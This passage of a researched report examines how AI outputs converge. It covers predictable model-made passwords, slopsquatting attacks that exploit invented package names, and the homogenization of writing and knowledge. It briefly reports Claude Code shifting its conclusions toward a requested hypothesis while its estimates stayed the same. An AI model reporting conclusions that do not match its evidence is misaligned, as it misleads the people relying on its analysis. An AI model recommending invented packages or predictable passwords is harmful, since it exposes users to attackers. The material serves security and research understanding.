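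A lack of duplicates in a sample of passwords is only weak evidence that they are hard to guess. If a model picked evenly from a million passwords, a sample of 200 would contain no duplicates about 98% of the time. Any two users would have a one-in-a-million chance of getting the same password. That is enough variety for metaphors or shop names but far too little for passwords, because an attacker can guess from the list whether or not two users match. Most remedies that make a chatbot's writing more varied are therefore inadequate for passwords, since varied answers can still come from a short list.

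Outsiders may find real users' passwords harder to predict than these tests suggest, though. GitGuardian found that Claude Opus always began its passwords with a lowercase letter, while Irregular mostly got passwords that began with a capital G. Presumably the two companies used different prompts or settings, and an outsider wouldn't know which ones a particular user had.

GitGuardian also looked for model-made passwords in use by comparing 34 million passwords that had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub between November 2025 and March 2026 with the character patterns in its samples. It classed about 28,000, or 0.08%, as model-made and concluded that the problem is not widespread. Both companies have a commercial interest in security worries, and GitGuardian's post ends by recommending its own product, so this conclusion is more credible than the opposite would have been.

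The count could be too high or too low. If the method wrongly flagged one ordinary password in a thousand, that alone would produce 34,000 false hits, but GitGuardian's strict thresholds would miss many model-made passwords. The count also covers only passwords that programmers left in their code on GitHub, not the ones people use for email or banking, and a password on a public page is compromised however random it is. The 0.08% therefore shows that model-made passwords are rare among those leaked in code, but not how many people rely on one elsewhere or whether anyone has broken into an account by predicting one.

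People's own passwords are a low standard of comparison. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *The world's most popular passwords for 2026 have been revealed* that a variant of "123456" is still the most popular password in the world. *Understanding Password Preferences, Memorability, and Security through a Human-Centered Lens* (2026) found that AI-generated passwords had significantly higher entropy than people's own, though people remembered them less reliably. Entropy scores based on single strings would overrate the AI's passwords, for the reason above. A chatbot's suggestion is probably still safer than "123456", but it is not safer than a password from a password manager's random generator.

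Using that generator also fixes the problem, because it draws every character from a source of randomness designed to be unpredictable, so the model's habits don't affect the password. AI coding agents can run a secure generator with a single command, but they don't always do so. Irregular found that Claude Code with Opus 4.6 usually used one when asked to "generate" a password, but might make up a password when asked to "suggest" one. Agents also choose passwords during larger jobs, such as setting up a database, and the programmer may not know. Irregular therefore recommends technical controls that block or replace passwords the model makes up, with written instructions to the agent only as a backup.

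### Packages that don't exist

Programmers usually rely on ready-made pieces of code, called packages, which they download by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. By itself this is a nuisance, because the download fails and the programmer has to look for something else.

But anyone can publish a package under most unused names. If somebody publishes malicious code under a name that models tend to invent, the same recommendation that used to cause an error message now installs that code. Security researchers call this attack *slopsquatting*. It depends on repetition, since a name that a model invents only once is of little use to an attacker.

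Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. Invented names made up 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open ones. To test whether the names recurred, the researchers took 500 prompts that had already produced an invented name and sent each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. Many invented names are therefore stable for a given model, many others are accidents, and few fall in between. Most of the names (81% of the distinct ones) appeared in only one model's output.

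Making the output more varied doesn't solve this problem either. Higher temperatures made the models invent more packages, and at the highest settings the open models named more fake packages than real ones. Lower temperatures reduced the number, but even at temperature 0 a model still gives a fake name if that name is its most likely answer.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) sent the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Across 199,840 outputs, invented names accounted for 3.6% to 5.0% of package mentions, depending on the model. The best commercial models had about the same rate two years earlier, but this time the openly available DeepSeek model did no worse than the others. The models did not look anything up, so an agent that searches the package registry first might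 do better.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. The figure was 127 in earlier versions of the paper, but for the fourth version, in November 2026, Churilov checked every name against the live registries and found that some of the supposed inventions were correct code. The 104 names are less than 5% of the 2,282 that the models invented between them, but they account for 42% of all mentions of invented names. An outsider who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models at once. However, four of the names belong to a section of npm where only its owner can publish, and PyPI blocks some others.

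Two models that invent the same package name have made a correlated error. When outsiders can predict the error, somebody can also choose its consequences. Whoever registers the invented name decides what the package does, whereas nobody chooses how much harm a shared wrong dose causes.

The same thing happens with skills, the packaged instructions that AI agents can install for particular tasks. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) found that models repeated some invented skill names in as many as 7.8 out of 10 tries, and that different model families came up with identical names.

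### Whether anyone takes the names

Spracklen knew of no confirmed attacks of this kind, according to IT Brew's *why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025). The evidence since then is mixed.

Churilov found that within about six months people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or roughly 1%. One package contained malware, and npm removed it. Another was empty, and a third was a placeholder whose publisher said it was reserving the name. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22. Some may be harmless projects that happen to have the same name, and researchers sometimes register names to keep attackers from using them.

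Separately, at least 23 of the package names that the models suggested had previously been used for malware, which the registries had since removed. This doesn't prove that attackers got the names from a model, because the models may have learned them from text written about the packages while they were still available.

Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for six months, so outsiders could have copied it. They registered 1 of the 104 names on the list and 24 of the 2,178 others, about 1% in both cases. But the comparison was small and could reliably detect only an increase from 1% to about 10% or more.

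The 1% figure shows that attackers did not rush to register these names in mid-2026. It is a much weaker measure of how dangerous the names are, because it counts each name once, however often models suggest it. One name that models suggest often could do more damage than hundreds that they rarely suggest. Anyone who looks for an unregistered name later can also still register it. The most important number is how many programmers installed a malicious package because a model recommended it, and nobody has counted them.

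Attackers may also be acting without such a list. Loupia (2026), in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*, reported that a hacking campaign had published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours, under plausible names like those that models invent. But a plausible name is weak evidence that a model suggested it, since attackers used lookalike names long before chatbots existed.

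### Checking the name

Looking up each recommended package in the registry before installing it catches only names that nobody has registered, which are harmless. As Spracklen and colleagues point out, this check fails once an attacker has published something under the name, because the package then exists. A programmer also needs to judge whether the package is trustworthy, for example from its age, its publisher and how many people use it. A company can go further and let its programmers and agents install only packages from an approved list, though somebody then has to keep the list up to date.

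Developers can also make models invent fewer names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), adding relevant real package names to the prompt cut the average rate of invention in Python across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system that checks package names as the model writes. Spracklen and colleagues got a larger reduction, from 16.1% to 2.7%, by fine-tuning a small DeepSeek model on answers that contained only real packages, but the model's score on a standard programming test also fell, from 51.4% to 25.3%.

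The registries can do more than any single developer, because blocking an invented name protects the users of every model that produces it. Since the names are predictable, the registries can run the same models as an attacker and find the same names. Churilov sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team, which reported that its existing rules left 41 of the names open to registration.

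## Whether people's own writing and ideas become more alike

Even when a chatbot gives many users the same suggestion, their own work may stay varied. To find out, researchers compare what people write with and without an assistant.

Many of these experiments find that AI help improves each person's work but makes the whole set less varied. A small example shows how both can happen. Suppose five writers each invent a different plot, and a judge scores their stories 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9 out of 10. An assistant then offers all five the same plot, which would earn a 7. If the writers take it only when it beats their own, the scores become 7, 7, 7, 7 and 9. The average rises from 5.4 to 7.4 and nobody does worse. But four of the five stories now share a plot, so an editor who wants five different stories for an anthology no longer has enough.

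If the assistant had offered each writer a different plot scoring 7, the scores would have been the same and the group would have lost no variety.

### Stories, essays and brainstorming

For *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser had 293 people write very short stories. Some worked alone, and others could get either one plot idea or up to five from GPT-4. Readers rated the stories written with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the least creative writers gained the most. But these stories were also more similar to one another than the stories people wrote alone.

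A later experiment suggests that the loss of variety came from how the researchers supplied the ideas. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) repeated the story task with 300 plots produced by ten different AI personas. The stories were about as diverse as ones people wrote alone, with some evidence that they were more diverse when each writer saw a single plot. This is the version of the anthology example in which everyone gets a different 7. But somebody has to set up the personas, and a person who asks an ordinary chatbot for a plot gets one from its default persona.

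Two other early experiments tested essay writing and idea generation. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote argumentative essays with an instruction-tuned model produced a less diverse set of essays, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). Writing with the base version of GPT-3 had no such effect, which fits the evidence that post-training makes a model's most likely answers even more likely. In a study of 36 people, Anderson and colleagues found that ideas produced with ChatGPT were more alike as a group than those produced with a deck of creativity cards, even though each user felt more productive with ChatGPT.

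Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, found that people's ideas become less diverse when they use AI, but they differ on how much. Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Generative AI and Creativity*, combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI were somewhat more creative than people working alone (an effect size of 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (−0.86). De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 61 results from 19 studies and found only a small loss of diversity. The conference version of their paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous*, gives the average effect as 0.334.

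If similarity scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an effect of 0.334 means that a randomly chosen score from the AI group is higher than one from the other group 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For an effect of 0.86, the figure is 73%.

The smaller estimate is probably the better guide, because De Rooij and Biskjaer looked specifically for studies of diversity and included work up to early 2026, whereas only a minority of the studies that Holzner and colleagues pooled had measured diversity. An average also hides differences between tasks. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transportation, and weaker for open-ended exercises, such as listing uses for a paperclip.

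*What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) points out that in most of this research, a person does the task and the AI helps. AI systems can now do most of the writing, with a person contributing at only one stage, and the older experiments are a poor guide to this arrangement.

### Whose style the writing moves toward

When people's writing becomes more alike, some writers change more than others. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had 118 people from India and the United States write about culturally familiar subjects, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions moved Indian participants' writing toward American styles, rather than moving both groups toward a midpoint. A measure of similarity alone would not have shown which group changed.

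In *Interrogating Design Homogenization in Web Vibe Coding*, Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026) worry that websites will become more alike too. In vibe coding, someone describes the site they want in ordinary language and an AI tool builds it. A request for "a playful website appealing to children" doesn't specify layout or colors, so the model chooses them. Japanese web design tends to pack a lot of information onto a page, but in one example models chose a minimalist layout and justified it as a Japanese preference. Of the six tools the researchers tried, only Replit prompted users for more detail when the request was too short.

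Shin and colleagues recommend "productive friction", meaning that the tool should question the user's assumptions and offer alternatives before it finishes a design. That seems sensible, but the paper is an analysis of risks based on the six tools and 63 articles, posts and other sources. It did not measure whether finished websites look more alike, though it gives a reason to run that experiment.

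### What happens when a model edits

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) tested whether people keep their own ideas when they write a draft alone and then ask a chatbot to tidy it up. They used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, which the students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT, and revised after feedback from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts and the same feedback to three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and compared the models' revisions with the students'.

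The students made small changes in many different directions, while all three models made larger changes that moved the essays in the same direction, even when asked to correct only the grammar. One student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars." Claude Haiku's grammar edit dropped the "perhaps" and added that America would not be ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

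Abdulhai and colleagues report that the edited essays shifted in the same direction and also became less diverse. The shift alone would not make them more alike, because essays that all move by the same amount stay the same distance apart. The edited essays also ended up in a region of the embedding plot where no student's essay had been. The plot has only two dimensions and leaves out a lot, as the mistaken river and weaver clusters showed. Two other findings don't depend on the plot. The models changed the essays' vocabulary and roughly doubled the amount of emotional language.

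*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) reports a milder effect. When models polished or rephrased people's texts, the style became significantly less varied, but the meaning survived. The two results may differ less than they seem to, since a text can keep its subject and most of its content while losing the "perhaps" that made a claim cautious.

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran a trial in which 100 Americans wrote about whether money leads to happiness. 55 of the participants, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70% increase in essays that took no side, and heavy users more often said their essay was less creative and not in their own voice.

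That 70% is weaker evidence than a fully randomized comparison would give, because only access to the model was randomized. Participants chose how much to use it, and only 27 of the 55 relied on it extensively. People with no strong opinion about money may have been more willing to let a chatbot write the essay. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, though it would dilute the effect of heavy use.

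### Cases where variety survives

Twelve of those 55 people did not let the model write any of their essay. Other people use a chatbot but cut whatever sounds machine-made. These habits limit how alike people's writing becomes, but they also make the similarity harder to measure. If writers delete a few words known to be typical of chatbots but keep the chatbot's argument, counting those words will make the essays look more varied even though the ideas are just as alike.

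The best experiment with contrary results on ideas is *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which had 844 participants according to Holzner and colleagues. Each person saw a few example ideas for using an everyday object and then added one of their own. The researchers showed those new ideas to later participants, so any effect of AI could build up over time, as it might in a real culture. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, people's ideas became more diverse as a group, but the individual ideas were no more creative.

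This reverses the result of the story experiment, and the design may explain why. The AI ideas were added to a chain of human ones, so they could introduce something earlier participants hadn't thought of. Participants also had to come up with an idea themselves and couldn't ask a chatbot to develop it. Seeing AI ideas in passing may have quite different effects from using AI to do the work.

AI can also produce variety when it does nearly all of the work. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents each study 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. 73 teams of researchers had already studied this question with identical data, and the paper compared the agents with 20 of those teams. A *specification* is one way of setting up the statistical analysis, including which countries to cover and what to control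 for.

| | Average specifications per team or run | Estimates that can't rule out zero effect |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams | 15.9 | 58.5% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 17.9 | 60.8% |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 52.9 | 76.8% |

Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code tried about three times as many specifications. Most of the agents' estimates were still close to the human ones. For a factual question this is good, because a result is more believable when many different methods produce it.

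The count of specifications overstates the variety somewhat, since 50 analyses can be small variations on one approach. Codex used the same standard type of regression in 95% of its runs. When the agents combined several survey questions into one measure of support, both differed from the human teams in the same direction, apparently because they chose more uniform sets of questions. Their conclusions were also easy to manipulate. When Claude Code was told to look for results that supported the hypothesis, its rate of favorable verdicts rose from 10% to 90%, although its estimates hardly changed.

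How alike the results become probably depends a lot on the task. A data analysis involves dozens of choices, and an agent with time and computing power can try many of them in one run, whereas someone who asks for a metaphor usually gets only one.

### After people stop using the assistant

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested whether AI help keeps making people's work more alike after they stop using it. About half of the 61 students in the study used ChatGPT for creative tasks on five consecutive days, while the rest worked alone. Everyone then worked without it on the seventh day and again about a month later.

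The ChatGPT group had been more creative during the five days, but that advantage disappeared as soon as they lost access. Some of the similarity remained a month later, when the students listed uses for a sponge. The average similarity was then 0.39 in the ChatGPT group and 0.33 in the other group, compared with 0.35 and 0.36 before the experiment.

This result would be worrying if it held up, because the drawback outlasted the benefit for these students. But a gap of 0.06 on one task with 61 people is weak evidence. De Rooij and Biskjaer found signs of the same carry-over in a small group of studies, though Dolan reports that they consider this finding tentative.

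### Signs of change outside the laboratory

Experiments can show that an assistant makes people's work more alike under particular conditions, but not whether this has happened outside the experiment, where people choose when to use AI and many other things change at the same time.

*The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, by Moon, Kushlev and colleagues, analyzed personal statements by 372,793 college applicants, some written before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 and some after. After the release, the words became more varied but the ideas became less so, both within essays and between them. Raters still judged the later essays to be more creative, even when they considered many essays together, apparently because the varied vocabulary impressed them.

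Anyone who judges variety by reading a few well-phrased essays could therefore miss the convergence. Similarly, when Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write like a startling poet, the embeddings spread out but the number of ideas barely increased.

The shifts were largest among minority applicants. Chatbots may not be the only reason, since the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions in 2023 and many colleges then changed their essay questions. But Moon and colleagues ran three controlled experiments in which AI use produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas, so AI probably explains at least part of the change. Times Higher Education's *Low-income students more likely to submit AI admissions essays* (2026) describes a separate review of tens of thousands of essays at one selective college, where the language also became more alike after 2022.

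*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* found that the range of stylistic complexity in online writing narrowed sharply when ChatGPT appeared, and that heavier use predicted further narrowing. This doesn't contradict the admissions study, because each essay can use a richer vocabulary while writers differ less from one another in complexity.

The measured convergence in scientific writing is tiny. *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, papers from other countries became more similar to American ones, by 0.5% in engineering and technology and 0.2% in the social sciences. ChatGPT is a plausible cause because there was no such trend beforehand. But the average similarity was already above 0.8, so it had little room to increase.

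Counts of particular words show a much bigger change. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (Cokyasar, 2026) examined 1.8 million articles from 256 engineering journals. In the abstracts, 31 words associated with language models appeared 82% more often than the trend before 2023 predicted, while use of four equally formal control words fell by 16%. In a sample of full articles, use of the 31 words rose by 99%. Only 3.7% of articles in 2025 disclosed AI help with writing, and four-fifths of those came from one publisher.

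These counts are good evidence that many engineers' prose has changed in the same way, but they don't measure lost variety. When a rare word becomes fairly common, it can spread a field's usage more evenly across its vocabulary, at least for a while. Although the wording changed, the length of the articles and of their reference lists stayed within 4% of the earlier trend.

AI models also wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a major machine learning conference. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews scored papers a point higher on average than human reviews did and gave less weight to clarity and significance. Reviewers who hand the job to a chatbot might be more lenient anyway, so the model may not account for the whole difference. Either way, authors who learn what scores well in AI reviews have a reason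 to write that way, even if they never use AI themselves.

De Rooij and Biskjaer found a small but significant loss of diversity across real-world studies overall. There are few such studies, and none could randomly assign people to use AI. AI is the most likely common cause of the changes since 2022, but there is better evidence that individual writers become more alike when they use it than about how much more alike whole populations have become.

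### If writers keep adapting to an assistant

Small effects could add up if people use an assistant for years and its habits become theirs. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, built a mathematical model of this process. It represents a writer's style as a set of probabilities, such as how often a sentence contains a semicolon. After each round of writing with the assistant, writer $i$'s style becomes

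$$p_i^{t+1} = (1-\alpha_i)\,p_i^t + \alpha_i\big[(1-\lambda_i)\,r_i + \lambda_i\,q^t\big]$$

Here $p_i^t$ is the writer's current style, $r_i$ is the style the writer would prefer, and $q^t$ is the assistant's style. The number $\alpha_i$ is how quickly the writer changes, and $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the writer conforms, from 0 (ignoring the assistant) to 1 (copying it completely).

Suppose Ana likes semicolons in 10% of her sentences, Ben likes them in 50%, and the assistant uses them in 80%. Both writers have a $\lambda$ of 0.75. Ana settles at 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 80%, or 62.5%, and Ben settles at 72.5%. The gap between them shrinks from 40 points to 10. The value of $\alpha$ affects only how long this takes.

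The assistant may also change, if its developer trains it on what users write. In that case Ana and Ben pull a shared assistant toward their own average of 30%. A personalized assistant learns partly from its own user and partly from everyone. If $\rho$ is the share of new training that comes from its own user, and all writers conform equally, the gap between two writers ends up at

$$\frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}$$

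times the gap between their preferred styles. The table shows where Ana and Ben end up in each case.

| Assistant | Ana | Ben | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 50% | 40 points |
| Shared, never updated | 62.5% | 72.5% | 10 points |
| Shared, learns from both equally | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| Personalized, $\rho = 2/3$ | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| Personalized, $\rho = 1$ | 10% | 50% | 40 points |

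Training a shared assistant on its users' writing changes the style they converge on. It also makes their writing more alike than a fixed assistant would, unless they all conform to it equally. In simulations with 100 writers who conformed to different degrees, the updated assistant left less variety than the fixed one.

In the model, writing styles stay varied as long as writers have different preferences and keep some attachment to them. With a shared assistant, that variety disappears if no one keeps any attachment ($\lambda = 1$ for everyone). Personalizing the assistant preserves more variety, and in the simulations full personalization left about three times as much diversity as none (0.171 against 0.057, where 0 means identical styles). The model covers style but not ideas.

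#### Why people might conform too much

Thejaswi and colleagues then let the writers choose $\lambda$ for themselves. Writing like the assistant brings a benefit $b$, because readers and reviewers find standard prose clear. Departing from one's own style has a cost $c$. Writers also get a benefit $\theta$ from being different from one another. If all writers are alike in these respects and $b$ is greater than $\theta$, each of them will choose

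$$\lambda = \frac{b-\theta}{b-\theta+c}$$

The best choice for the group has $2\theta$ in place of $\theta$, or is 0 if $b$ is less than $2\theta$. The extra $\theta$ appears because Ana's distinctive style also makes Ben's stand out, a benefit Ana has no reason to count. With $b = 3$, $c = 1$ and $\theta = 1$, each writer chooses a $\lambda$ of 2/3 when 1/2 would be better for everyone. Diversity, measured by squared distances between styles, would be 2.25 times as high if they all chose 1/2.

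In the hiring example, too, each firm gained by adopting an algorithm that could leave both firms worse off. Here even a writer who refuses to conform loses something, because everyone else's style has moved toward the assistant's. But if people don't value being distinctive, $\theta$ is 0 and there is no loss. A shared style is then just a useful convention, as it arguably is in a safety manual.

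Nobody has estimated these numbers from real writers, and the formulas for how much people choose to conform assume that each writer's quirks are unrelated to everyone else's. The most important assumption is probably that $r_i$ never changes. If Ana comes to like semicolons after years of seeing them, her preferred style moves toward the assistant's too, and the model underestimates how much variety she and Ben will lose. To find out whether this happens, researchers would have to follow the same writers for years and regularly ask them to write without help.

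## Whether the range of knowledge people meet is narrowing

People who get their facts from the same few chatbots may all learn the same things about a subject and miss the same other things. *Epistemic narrowing* is a shrinking of the range of claims, viewpoints and methods that people meet and use. The argument that AI is causing it has four premises:

1. Models offer a narrower range of claims than the sources they replace.
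2. People rely on models instead of those sources.
3. What people then write feeds later models and search results, so the narrowing builds on itself.
4. The claims that disappear were worth having.

The narrowing is a one-time loss if it doesn't cause further narrowing. It may not be a loss at all if the missing claims were mostly false or trivial.

### Counting the claims

The best evidence that models offer a narrower range of knowledge comes from Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?* They tested 27 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and GPT families, released between late 2022 and 2025, on 155 topics. The topics ranged from democracy and nuclear weapons to K-pop, and many were people or events from one of 12 countries. Each model answered 200 differently worded requests per topic, such as "write me an essay about democracy".

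A language model then split the 1.7 million replies into 70 million separate claims, and the researchers grouped two claims together if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" belong in the same group. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" counts as a different claim because it implies the other two but neither of them implies it.

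If group $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of all the claims, the diversity score is

$$D = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

This is an effective number of claims, like the effective number of ideas in the metaphor experiments. Three claims with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% score 2.8, and they would score 3 if they were equally common.

Samples of equal size would understate the difference in variety between a repetitive source and a varied one, because they would miss more of the varied source's claims. Wright and colleagues therefore trimmed the samples until each covered about the same estimated proportion of its source's claims.

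For comparison, they applied the same procedure to up to 40 of the top Google results for each topic. Every model scored lower than the web pages. The most varied model, GPT-5, scored 2,621, while the web pages scored 3,110, which is 18.7% higher. The University of Copenhagen's press release about the research, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), says GPT-5 was 18.7% less varied, but its score was only 15.7% lower. The true gap is probably larger, because the web sample was too small to cover as much of its source as the models' samples did.

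Most models were much further behind. The average score was about 940 when models answered from their training alone, and about 1,600 when software first gave them relevant passages from web pages, a method called *retrieval*. Larger models scored lower than smaller ones. But in every family except Qwen, newer models were more varied than older ones, and Gemma 3 and GPT-5 made the biggest gains. This is evidence that variety doesn't inevitably fall with each generation. It is compatible with the finding that newer models repeat themselves more, because that finding came from sending models the same request many times, while Wright and colleagues varied the wording.

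These scores are a flawed measure of lost knowledge for two reasons. First, they count false claims as much as true ones, so a small model that makes things up would score well. Second, the baseline represents someone who reads 40 web pages. Most people who search open one or two, usually near the top of the list, so they may also see much the same claims as everyone else. The web does offer more variety within easy reach, but a fairer test of what people learn would compare one chatbot reply with one or two popular pages.

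Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about eight countries with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English articles significantly more for five of the countries, and the local-language articles significantly more for none. The researchers asked all the questions in English, so this doesn't show what local users would get in their own language. But someone who asks in English about another country's history will mostly get what English speakers have written about it.

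### Which claims drop out

Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, looked for the claims missing from models' answers, which a diversity score doesn't identify. They asked eight families of open models for the best way to deal with climate change, using 64 wordings and sending each one 50 times, and compared base models with the finished versions.

Post-training made the models mention renewable energy much more often, and social and political change and alternative economic systems less often. The odds that an answer mentioned renewable energy were about 45 times as high in the larger post-trained models as in the base models. The share of answers mentioning it rose by a smaller factor. If a topic appeared in 10% of answers, for example, multiplying its odds by 45 would raise that to 83%, or about eight times as many answers. In answers about poverty and homelessness,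 universal basic income and retraining came up more often after post-training, and landlord and pension reform came up less often.

Nuclear energy appeared less often in the open models' answers after post-training, but it was common in answers from newer models such as Claude Haiku and GPT-5 Nano. The topics that drop out therefore depend partly on the developer. Asking those newer models to brainstorm before answering recovered only some of the missing topics. ClimateGPT, a model trained for climate questions, stayed closest to the base models' range of topics.

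However, the prompts asked for the best approach in a single sentence, so the answers had to leave things out. A user who asked for ten approaches might well have seen landlord reform among them. The base models are also a convenient baseline rather than a record of what people think. Peter and colleagues accept that some of the exclusions may be desirable, since post-training also removes toxic material.

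Summaries leave things out too. Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, had 18 models rank the sentences of 120 web documents by importance. They compared each model's top fifth with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical 70-sentence document, each reader or model picks 14 sentences. Two readers share about 4.1 of these, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 share 8.7.

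Much of this overlap comes from the sentences' position and length. After subtracting that part, two readers share 0.6 more sentences than expected and these two models share 2.8. That is unusually high for models, since a typical pair shares about 1.3. The comparison also favors the models, because they all had the same instruction while readers had none, and because the researchers kept only a random selection of each heavy highlighter's marks. Randomly sampling the two models' choices in the same way halved their lead over the readers.

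The best models agree with a reader about as well as another reader does, so the paper's title makes them sound more out of touch than they are. But readers disagree among themselves much more than recent models do. A thousand people who read an article will take different things from it, but if they all read AI summaries instead, they will probably get many of the same points.

Judgments can narrow in the same way. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a home for repairs, most of the models said 24 hours almost every time. The models' answers were usually within the range of the human ones, but the spread differed significantly on 20 questions. The paper lists the typical distance from the median answer for 22 of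 the questions. By that measure, the models' answers were closer together on 13 questions, people's were closer together on 5, and 4 were ties.

One exception was how long the government may detain an immigrant before deportation. The median answer was 10 days for people and 90 for models, and the models' answers varied more than people's. Patel and colleagues see signs that the models lean toward the government. The models may instead have been reproducing legal rules. US law generally gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and 24 hours is a common legal minimum for a landlord's notice. A shared answer is less worrying when it comes from the law than when it replaces a range of opinions, but it would still be a concern on a jury, whose job is to supply those opinions.

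### Whether people have stopped looking elsewhere

Chatbots seem to have replaced some other sources. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) cites research on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers answer each other's questions. Programmers posted about a quarter fewer questions there, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) cites a similar pattern on Wikipedia, where people read and write less about subjects that ChatGPT handles well.

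Neither drop shows that people now meet a narrower range of claims. As Kallel and El Louadi point out, programmers may be having the same discussions in private chats and company wikis, where researchers can't count them. Also, some chatbot users would not otherwise have looked anything up. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, so people can come to rely on a model without choosing to. However, answers that draw on retrieved pages are more varied than those a model gives from its training alone. A direct test would record what the same people read before and after they started using a chatbot.

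#### Why people might choose a narrower source

People might switch from full research to a chatbot even if they know that it leaves things out. *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) simulates 25 people who repeatedly choose between full research, a cheaper AI version and doing nothing. Suppose full research brings insights worth 13 and the AI version brings insights worth 12. If both cost 10, full research has the higher net gain, 3 against 2. If the AI version is 20% cheaper, it costs 8 and its net gain rises to 4. A person who chooses it is then better off, but everyone else loses whatever the full research would have added to public knowledge.

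In the simulation, the truth is a bell-shaped curve with common ideas in the middle and rare ones at the edges. Full research draws from the whole curve. The AI version draws only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which excludes more than 40% of the curve. Public knowledge is an estimate of the curve based on the last 100 draws. Peterson measures how far it is from the truth by the Hellinger distance, which for a list of separate answers is

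$$H(p,q) = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}}$$

The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. In the earlier example, preference training changed shares of 50/30/20 to 78/17/5, a distance of 0.22.

After nine generations, public knowledge was 0.09 from the truth when AI had no price advantage, 0.22 when AI was 20% cheaper and 0.40 when it was half price. The paper gives the increase from no price advantage to half price as a factor of 3.2, but 0.40 is about 4.4 times 0.09.

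Generational turnover greatly increases the loss, because every ten rounds newcomers take existing public knowledge to be the full range and search only within it. Without this turnover, public knowledge loses its rarest parts once and then stops narrowing. The loss is also smaller when people quickly notice that rare knowledge has become valuable, and it is minimal when the AI covers knowledge within two standard deviations of the mean instead of 0.75.

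Nobody has measured where that cutoff lies for real chatbots, and they probably don't have a sharp one, since they do occasionally produce rare ideas. GPT-5's diversity score was 84% of the web's. This score doesn't measure the same thing as Peterson's cutoff, but it suggests a milder loss than the default simulation assumes.

#### If people stop learning for themselves

Acemoglu and colleagues model a loss in the amount of knowledge rather than its variety. This loss could happen even if every chatbot gave different answers. In their model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms. People who work on a problem learn both, and some of the general knowledge reaches everybody, as when a programmer posts a solution on Stack Overflow. AI supplies the specific knowledge directly, so people put in less effort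 and produce less general knowledge.

General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. Let $X_t$ be the accuracy of a community's general knowledge in period $t$, let $E_t$ be what people's efforts add to it, and let $\Sigma^2$ be how much the world changes. Then

$$\frac{1}{X_{t+1}} = \frac{1}{X_t + E_t} + \Sigma^2$$

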